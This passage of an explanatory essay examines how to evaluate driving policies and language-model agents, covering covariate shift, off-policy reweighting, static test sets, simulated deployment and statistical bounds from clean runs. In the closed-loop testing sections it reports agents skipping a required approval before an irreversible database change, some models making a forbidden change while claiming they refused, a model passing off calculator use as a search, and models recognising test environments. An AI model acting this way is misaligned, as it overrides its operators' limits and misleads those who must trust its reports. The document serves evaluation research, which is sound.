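where $x_i$ is the position of view $i$ and $\hat x$ is the car's endpoint. If distances are in meters, a view half a meter from the endpoint gets 29% of the weight of a view exactly there, and one a meter away gets less than 1%. The final score is the first stage's score times the weighted average of the second stage's.

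Across 83 planners on nuPlan, this score correlated at 0.89 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. The simpler distance error had almost no correlation. But the closed-loop runs lasted only eight seconds, and the planners received exact positions instead of camera images, so the comparison provides little evidence about longer drives or the quality of the rendering.

The rendered views also cover only some of the bad situations a car can get into. Cao and colleagues discard any starting position where the car would already be off the road, in a collision or breaking certain traffic rules. The weights always add up to one, so a planner whose car ends up five meters from every view is still scored on the nearest ones. A planner that leaves the road gets a zero in the first stage, but one that makes a legal, unusual move may be tested in states its car would not have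 reached.

### Repeating the previous action

A network that has learned to repeat its previous action, like the braking car that Spencer and colleagues describe, scores especially well on recordings but drives badly on the road. Suppose an expert alternates between waiting 20 seconds at a red light and driving for 20 seconds, and the network chooses *brake* or *go* ten times per second. On recordings, a network that repeats the previous action is wrong only when the light changes, which is 2 of every 400 decisions, or 0.5%. A network that looks at the light but misreads 2% of the images makes four times as many errors.

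In closed loop, the second network occasionally brakes for a moment, then drives on. If the first network starts at a red light, it never moves. The state "green light, previous action *brake*" makes up 1 in 400 of the expert's states but half of the first network's, a ratio of 200.

Dauner and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the inputs to their small network. Given only the car's current motion, it scored 69 in open loop and 51 in closed loop. Adding the previous two seconds of motion raised the open-loop score to 72 and lowered the closed-loop score to 38. When the network was also given the route, the extra history made little difference to either score. Wang, Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier result in which a network given only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes, a widely used set of driving recordings.

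Researchers disagree about what goes wrong. According to Spencer and colleagues, de Haan and colleagues argued in 2019 that the network misidentifies the cause of the expert's action, which would explain why giving it more information can make it drive worse. Spencer and colleagues reply that nothing in those experiments was hidden from the network, so in the Easy regime, with varied enough data, behavior cloning would find the right rule. They attribute the failure to covariate shift, made worse because the network's previous action is one of its inputs.

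Both accounts fit the traffic-light example. The light is the cause, and the recordings contain evidence for it, but only in the one image per cycle where the light has just turned green. Spencer and colleagues' reweighting method would count that image 200 times as much. According to Spencer and colleagues, de Haan and colleagues' remedy requires the expert to intervene, as DAgger does, but can need far less data.

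A simpler remedy is to withhold the car's own motion from the network. PlanCNN does this, and Dauner and colleagues suggest this may be why it drove best among the learned planners they tested. But an agent sometimes needs its history, like the robots that Zeng and colleagues studied.

### Lower loss and worse rollouts

The same problem affects the numbers that developers watch during training. Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026) prove in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)* that when two policies copy the same expert, the one with much lower error on the expert's states can have much higher error on the states it reaches itself.

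Suppose a driver responds to two quantities, the distance to the car ahead and the car's sideways offset. The distance typically varies by 1 meter. The offset varies by only 1 centimeter because the driver keeps correcting it, and without correction it would grow by 20% per step. The right response to each is proportional to its size, with the same constant for both. Policy A responds perfectly to the distance but ignores the offset, so its typical error on recordings of the driver is 1 centimeter. Policy B responds perfectly to the offset but 10% too weakly to the distance, so its typical error is 10 centimeters and its squared error is 100 times Policy A's. When the policies drive, Policy B follows the car ahead a little loosely, while Policy A's offset grows from 1 centimeter to 2.4 meters in 30 steps.

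The expert keeps the offset small precisely because it is dangerous, and so the recordings contain little signal about how to handle it. Ordinary training updates a layer's weights mostly in the directions where its inputs vary a lot. DoPr multiplies the gradient $\nabla L$ by the inverse of $\Sigma_z$, the matrix that records how much the layer's inputs vary in each direction:

$$M = \nabla L \;\Sigma_z^{-1}$$

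It then passes $M$ to a standard optimizer such as Adam. The layer learns as if its inputs varied equally in every direction, so rare directions like the offset receive more of the training.

On a simulated humanoid, DoPr increased the final reward with all four standard optimizers that Zhang, Shah and colleagues tried, although the training and held-out losses didn't consistently improve. On two simulated robot-arm tasks, it raised the success rate even though the training loss was equal or higher. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on math solutions. With the standard optimizer, larger learning rates lowered the held-out loss but also reduced accuracy on a set of school math problems. With DoPr, a lower held-out loss generally came with higher accuracy.

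These are tests of a new method by its inventors, and for the robot tasks they reported each policy's best success rate at any point in training, which can be found only by running the policy. The language result also has other possible causes. The held-out solutions came from a different collection than the test problems, and a loss averaged over all tokens can improve on easy tokens while getting worse on the few decisive ones. The evidence that the loss can mislead is therefore stronger for the control tasks. These results don't contradict Foster and colleagues' guarantee for the logarithmic loss, because it only limits how much reward a policy can lose, and two policies within that limit may differ.

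### Reweighting logged runs

Statisticians have an exact correction for judging a new policy by an old policy's runs, provided that the old policy chose its actions at random with known probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the old policy, $\pi$ the new one and $G$ the total reward of a run. Each logged run gets the weight

$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

and the average of $wG$ over the logged runs estimates the new policy's average reward. The environment's factors in the probability of a run are the same for both policies, so they cancel, and nobody needs to know the dynamics. A run that the new policy would produce twice as often counts twice.

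The estimate is correct on average, but it can vary wildly. Suppose the old policy picks between two actions with equal probability, and the new one picks them with probabilities of 57% and 43%. The ratio is then 1.14 or 0.86. Its average is 1, and the average of its square is about 1.02. If the steps are independent, the average of $w^2$, called the second moment, is the product of the averages for the steps. After 500 steps it is

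$$1.02^{500} \approx 20{,}000$$

The average weight is still 1, but the typical run gets a weight of about 0.007, and a few very rare runs account for most of the total weight. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged runs by the second moment of the weights to estimate how many equally weighted runs would give similar precision.

| Steps per run | Second moment of the weights | Logged runs worth about 100 runs of the new policy |
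|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 102 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 122 |
| 100 | 7.2 | 720 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 2 million |

Reweighting therefore works well for short runs, such as a website choosing one article to show, and for policies that differ only slightly. To keep the second moment below 2 over 500 steps, the new policy in this example could move only from 50% to about 52%. Cai and colleagues encountered the same product of ratios when they reused a language model's long answers to train its next version.

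Part of the variance is avoidable. A reward at step 20 can't depend on an action at step 400, so the weight for that reward needs only the first 20 ratios. But if the only reward is for success at the end of a task, its weight needs the ratios from every step.

The method also fails if the new policy takes actions that the old one never took, since no logged run shows what follows. Recordings of human drivers pose another problem because nobody knows how likely the driver was to choose each steering angle. Aich and colleagues note that such methods have high variance in complex settings and that researchers haven't yet adapted them to environments like CARLA.

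### Models and value estimates

*Model-based* estimators use the logs to learn how the environment responds to actions, then run the new policy in the learned model. On the road with two positions, a short log of an old policy that sometimes errs is enough to learn what each action does in the middle and at the edge. We can then combine this with the learner's error rates to calculate that it makes 23 mistakes per 100 steps, without letting it drive. The variance doesn't explode with the number of steps, because these estimators don't multiply a long series of ratios.

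The method instead needs a model that is accurate wherever the new policy goes. If the logs come from an expert who never reaches the edge, the model has to extrapolate there, and its predictions become the inputs for its next predictions. The traffic in a driving simulator is a model in this sense, even when people wrote its rules. Dauner and colleagues replayed the human drivers' recorded routes in nuPlan's closed-loop test. The replays scored 94 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements and 80 when the cars followed IDM's rules. The planned driving was identical, so the 14-point difference came from the traffic model alone.

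*Value-based* estimators learn $Q(s,a)$ for the new policy from individual logged steps. The training target for a step that earned reward $r$ and led to state $s'$ is

$$r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a')$$

This formula averages over the actions that the new policy would choose, so it avoids Q-learning's bias toward actions whose values are overestimated. It can also combine pieces of different runs. If the van reaches the edge in one run and gets back from it in another, the estimator can value an unrecorded drive that does both. But the logs must cover the new policy's states and actions, and the network must be able to represent the policy's values accurately, because an error in one state's value spreads to the states that lead to it.

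A combined estimator, usually called *doubly robust*, starts from the value estimates and uses reweighting only to correct the difference between predicted and logged outcomes. Large weights do little harm when the estimates are good, because they multiply small differences. The correction is needed most when the estimates are poor, but over 500 steps its weights are as unstable as they are with reweighting alone.

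## The argument that no fixed test set contains the states that matter

In driving, a network can score well on recordings and still crash when it controls the car. Some researchers go further and argue that no fixed collection of tests could be good enough for an agent that acts over many steps. The full argument has five premises:

1. The designer fixes a static test set before the agent under test acts.
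2. The states an agent meets depend on its own policy.
3. That policy differs from whatever produced the test inputs.
4. The possible histories multiply with every step, so no collection covers them all.
5. Good behavior in the covered states doesn't settle how the agent will behave in the others.

The conclusion is that a score on a static test set doesn't give an upper limit on the failure rate in use, even one that holds only with some stated confidence.

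A static score could support a bound if the test inputs were a fair sample of the states the agent will meet, if they covered all of those states, or if good behavior in tested states guaranteed good behavior elsewhere. Premises 2 and 3 rule out a fair sample, premise 4 rules out full coverage, and premise 5 rules out the guarantee. An objection therefore needs to establish only one of these three conditions to defeat the conclusion.

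Work on language-model agents usually states only parts of the argument. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls exhaustive testing of long runs intractable because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with run length. *State-Induced Risk Amplification of AI Agents* calls for safety tests that account for how the state changes an agent's behavior. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a two-week trial of agents in a live laboratory and concludes that static benchmarks can't fully capture the risks that come with memory, tools and outside communication. However, a failure in a live trial doesn't prove that a static test would have missed it.

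OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) states the conclusion most broadly, saying that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behavior. OpenAI wrote this after a model built for long tasks failed, during limited internal use, in ways that existing tests hadn't captured. The five premises don't support a claim this broad, because a fixed set of evaluations can also include tasks that the agent carries out live.

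### Environments that undo mistakes

An acting agent's states depend on its policy, but the dependence can be weak when deviations shrink on their own, as in a valley. Suppose the road with two positions sloped so steeply that the van always rolled back to the middle one step after reaching the edge, whatever the learner did. The behavior-cloning learner, which errs 1% of the time in the middle and 98% of the time at the edge, would then be wrong at about 2% of its steps instead of 23.1%. Testing it on recordings of the expert would still give an error rate of 1%, which is too low by a factor of about two, but a designer could allow for that.

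This helps only if the designer knows that deviations fade while the *learner* is in control, and the designer can't learn that from recordings of the expert. A language-model agent's transcript also never returns to an earlier state. Its environment may allow recovery, since an agent can usually repair a file it has broken, but the agent has to notice the damage and fix it. The agents in the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied never fully did so.

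### Recordings of the agent itself

If the recordings come from the agent under test, premise 3 is false. The learner that has trained on edge images errs 1% of the time in the middle and 10% at the edge. If it drives 100 runs of 100 steps and the designer keeps all 10,000 images as a test set, with the correct action for each, about 109 of the images show the edge. The learner's error rate on this static set is 1.1%, the same as on the road apart from sampling error.

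Now the designer retrains the learner, perhaps to make it drive more smoothly, and it forgets how to steer back. It still errs 1% of the time in the middle, but it goes wrong 98% of the time at the edge. On the old recordings, its error rate is

$$0.989 \times 1\% + 0.011 \times 98\% \approx 2.1\%$$

On the road, the retrained learner is wrong 23.1% of the time, because it now spends 22.8% of its steps at the edge. Its error rate on the old recordings also rises, but understates the new rate on the road by a factor of 11. Old recordings can also overstate the error rate. If the designer had recorded the forgetful learner and then taught it to steer back, its error rate would be about 3% on those recordings but 1.1% on the road.

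So the premise becomes true when the agent being tested is not the one that made the recordings. This is the case when developers compare the next version of a system with the last one, which is largely why they want test sets.

The example also shows what a static score lacks. Let $d_{\text{test}}(s)$ be the share of the test inputs that are state $s$, and let $e(s)$ be the new policy's error rate in that state. Let $C$ again be the largest ratio of visit frequencies, here $d_\pi(s)/d_{\text{test}}(s)$. Then

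$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,e(s) \;\le\; C\sum_s d_{\text{test}}(s)\,e(s)$$

The left side is the error rate in use, and the sum on the right is the static score. For the retrained learner, $C$ is about 21, so the bound is 21 times 2.05%, or about 43%, which is correct but loose. If the test set contained no edge images, $C$ would be infinite and the bound would be useless.

A static score therefore bounds the error rate if we know $C$. But $C$ depends on how often the new policy reaches the edge, and a designer who has let the policy drive long enough to measure that has already seen how often it fails. Reweighting old runs can sometimes replace this driving, but only when the runs are short or the policy has barely changed.

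### Conversations resumed by a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe a compromise that OpenAI has tried, in which a new model continues real conversations that users had with an older one. They pick a random user message from recent ChatGPT traffic and delete everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks that reply for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

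The forecasts for three releases correlated at 0.91 with the rates measured afterward, on a logarithmic scale. This correlation exaggerates their accuracy, because some kinds of misbehavior are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model was about as accurate overall. The method was more useful for the 11 kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For eight of them, its forecast was closer to the measured rate than the old rate was.

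Williams and colleagues also measured how much it matters whose conversations the test uses. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and, after GPT-5.4's release, its own conversations. If the source of the conversations had been the only difference between the test and real use, the largest forecast error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The actual largest error was a factor of 21, for using the web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test software and the live product.

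This is the most direct evidence that premise 3 can be true and still do little harm, but it comes from a mild case. In a chat, the user writes part of every transcript, and the test takes only one reply from the new model, so the model never faces the consequences of its own earlier replies. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts in early experiments. They also warn against relying on the results when a new model can do things the old one couldn't.

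Agents that use tools are harder to test this way, because a new command needs a response that the old transcript may not contain. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model tried to tell the simulated continuations from the real ones. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% with them, where 50% is chance.

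That result is impressive, but the original transcript helps less when the new model takes a substantially different path, so the simulation is likely to be weakest where the new policy differs most from the old one.

### Sampling instead of covering

The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of a run. An agent that chooses among 10 commands at each turn can produce $10^{50}$ different sequences of commands in 50 turns, before counting what the environment might return.

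One objection is that a test set only needs states similar to those the agent will reach. Two screens of random noise, for example, are different states that call for the same action. For a van on an empty road, a grid of positions and angles may cover almost everything that matters. But the number of cases grows quickly when more details matter. If the right action depends on 20 separate yes-or-no facts in a transcript, there are about a million combinations, and with 40 there are about a trillion.

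Designers also can't easily know in advance which states an agent will treat as similar, as the Amidar agent showed when it had trouble with one extra filled segment. A test set can cover the state space by sampling each group of similar states only if its designer already knows which differences the agent ignores.

A better objection is that testing doesn't require coverage. A pollster can estimate an election result from a random sample of voters, and the size of the electorate hardly matters. In the same way, if the test runs are random draws from real use, the share that fail is a fair estimate of the failure rate, no matter how many histories are possible.

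*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to failures that nobody has thought of. It estimates the chance that the next session will show a kind of failure that no earlier session has shown. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species.

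Their method works like a bet against the claim that this chance is still at least, say, 10%. The bettor starts with 1 unit of money and multiplies it after each session by

$$1 + \lambda\,(0.1 - x)$$

where $x$ is 1 if the session showed a new kind of failure and 0 if it didn't, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bet. With $\lambda = 1$, the money grows by 10% after each session without a new kind of failure and shrinks to a tenth after each session with one. If the chance really is 10% or more, the money doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. So if it does reach 20, the tester can reject the claim with 95% confidence. Thirty-two sessions in a row without a new kind of failure are enough.

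The tester can check the total after every session and stop at any time. This works because the chance of meeting a new kind of failure never rises as testing reveals more kinds, so a session that counted as evidence earlier still counts later. Real tests find many new kinds of failure early on, which would bankrupt a single bettor, so the algorithm averages over many bet sizes and starting points.

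Li, Hays and colleagues tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, whose failures a language model had sorted into 538 kinds. The bound fell below 10% after 3,045 sessions on average. At most 21% of the sessions contained any failure, so with a bound of 10%, almost half of all failures could still be of an unseen kind. Using a cheaper, less accurate judge reduced the number of sessions that needed a trusted label to 896, but the test then took 8,943 sessions.

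This is the strongest reply to premise 4, and it succeeds. A tester doesn't have to list an agent's possible states to bound its failure rate. But the method assumes that the test sessions come from the same distribution as real use, or differ from it by a ratio that is known and limited. That is the same requirement as knowing $C$, with one important difference. Here the ratio concerns the *tasks*, and the agent under test produces the rest of each session itself. The tester chooses the tasks and can often say how their mix differs from real use, whereas the agent's policy decides which states follow. (In the experiment, the researchers treated the recorded sessions as the real use and sampled from them, so it checks the statistics but not whether a tester's tasks resemble what users will ask for.)

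### How far good behavior carries over

Models generalize, or no network would work on images or texts outside its training data. Language models often continue sensibly after unusual text, and a strong model could finish many software tasks that a weaker one had begun badly. Good behavior in tested states is therefore evidence, and sometimes good evidence, about behavior in other states, which makes premise 5 a modest claim.

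The strength of this evidence varies too much to establish a bound. In the handover experiments, most of the walking robots and several of the trading agents did well in their own runs but badly in states that another agent had left behind.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three conditions for inferring behavior in use from a test, which are a large enough sample, inputs that represent real use, and generalization. If generalization is in doubt, a tester can still bound the error rate. Suppose an agent errs in 1% of the tested kinds of state, and untested kinds make up 5% of its states in use. Even if it always errs in the untested ones, its error rate is below 6%. But that 5% depends on which states the agent reaches.

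### Letting the agent act during the test

Premise 1 does not apply to a closed-loop test, because the designer fixes only the starting tasks and the agent's actions produce the remaining states, including any that result from its mistakes. Closed-loop tests still have several problems.

Running each task once isn't enough. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) points out that language-model agents choose their actions partly at random, and a small early difference between two runs of the same task can lead to very different outcomes. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how much this matters by running nine models repeatedly on 20 office tasks in a simulated company, for 2,128 runs in all. A program compared the company's database before and after each run to find damage. One task required the agent to wait for a committee's approval before making an irreversible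 change.

Khurdi found that no model damaged the database on every run of a task. In the first group of models, 13 pairs of model and task produced damage, and a single run would have missed it 80% of the time on average. In a second group, the average was 57.5%, but there were only five such pairs. The most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, caused damage in only one task, where it skipped the approval in 5 of 32 runs. A single run would miss that 84% of the time, and a tester would need 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. One family of models sometimes made the forbidden change while reporting that it had refused, so a grader that read only the transcript would have counted those runs as safe.

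The test environment is another weak point. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) identifies six benchmarks that mainly test autonomy and control, all of which run in sandboxes. It found none that mainly tests how errors cascade through a plan with several steps. Agents may also recognize a sandbox. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled about 99% to 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It labeled 5.1% of resumed conversations as tests, which is a clear advantage of that method. A model can therefore often recognize a test when asked, but these figures don't measure whether it behaves differently in one.

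Testing an agent in the real environment before release would solve this, but the agent could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Developers who want realistic conditions have to release the agent to a few people under supervision, as OpenAI now recommends alongside testing.

Test runs are also usually shorter than real ones. Suppose an agent never fails in its first 50 turns and then has a 1% chance of failing at each turn. The agent would pass every 50-turn test, but 78% of 200-turn runs would fail. Wang, Bai and colleagues found sharp changes of this kind when they lengthened tasks step by step.

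Several evaluators raised this problem in 2026. OpenAI writes that an evaluation is most useful when its runs are as long as those in real use, and reports that its models got worse at remembering instructions in long runs. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that benchmarks vary task length and publish how performance falls as tasks get longer, so that operators can see how long they can trust an agent. *Emergence World* (2026), which concerns groups of agents that run for weeks or months, holds that nobody can confidently apply isolated test results to deployed agents until researchers have measured how behavior differs between short tests and long periods.

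If we could reliably extrapolate from short runs to long ones, much of this would be unnecessary. But Chen and colleagues' survey still lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long runs.

### What 10,000 clean runs establish

Even a perfect closed-loop test has trouble with rare failures. Suppose an agent fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance that $n$ test runs all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and solve for $p$:

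$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, called the *rule of three*, holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. An agent at that limit would fail about 300 times in a million runs. If one of the 10,000 runs had failed, the limit would be about 4.7 in 10,000.

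| Clean test runs | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million runs | Total running time at 8 hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 29,500 | 33 days |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 2,990 | 333 days |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 | 91 years |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 2,740 years |

Developers can run many copies of an agent at once instead of waiting 9 years, but they still have to pay for all the computing. The tests also lose much of their value when the agent changes, for example through retraining, because the clean runs came from the earlier version.

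The rule also requires the runs to be independent draws from real use. Running 100 tasks 100 times each gives 10,000 runs, but those runs bound the failure rate only on those 100 tasks. If the agent always fails on 1 in 50 real tasks, a random sample of 100 tasks will include none of those 13% of the time, however often the tester repeats the sampled tasks.

A clean test result is weaker evidence against rare failures than against common ones. Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% with 95% confidence, so a benchmark of ordinary size can be quite informative about common failures. But suppose a model's harm rate seems equally likely to be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000. After 520 clean prompts, the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 44%. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million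 conversations. A simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it.

Actively searching for failures is more efficient than waiting for them. In Kaur's example, a skilled attack succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. A single failed attack gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts for telling the two harm rates above apart. The percentages are illustrative, and a real tester would have to estimate them on models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. An attack that succeeds equally often against both models gives no evidence, however high its success rate. Searching also changes the distribution of test cases, so the share of attacks that succeed isn't an estimate of the failure rate in use.

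### The conclusion that survives

The claim that no fixed test set can contain the states that matter is too strong, because a recording of the agent's own runs contains them in the right proportions until the agent or its environment changes. In an environment that corrects deviations, recordings of a different agent may also be similar enough to serve as a test set.

The argument holds only as a claim about what a test score can guarantee. A score on states that another policy produced bounds an agent's error rate only if we also know how much more often the agent will visit each kind of state than the test does, and finding that out usually requires running the agent. A closed-loop test on tasks drawn from real use does give a bound, but only for the version tested, for runs no longer than the test runs, and in an environment that responds as the test environment did. At 95% confidence,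 that bound can't be lower than about three divided by the number of test runs.
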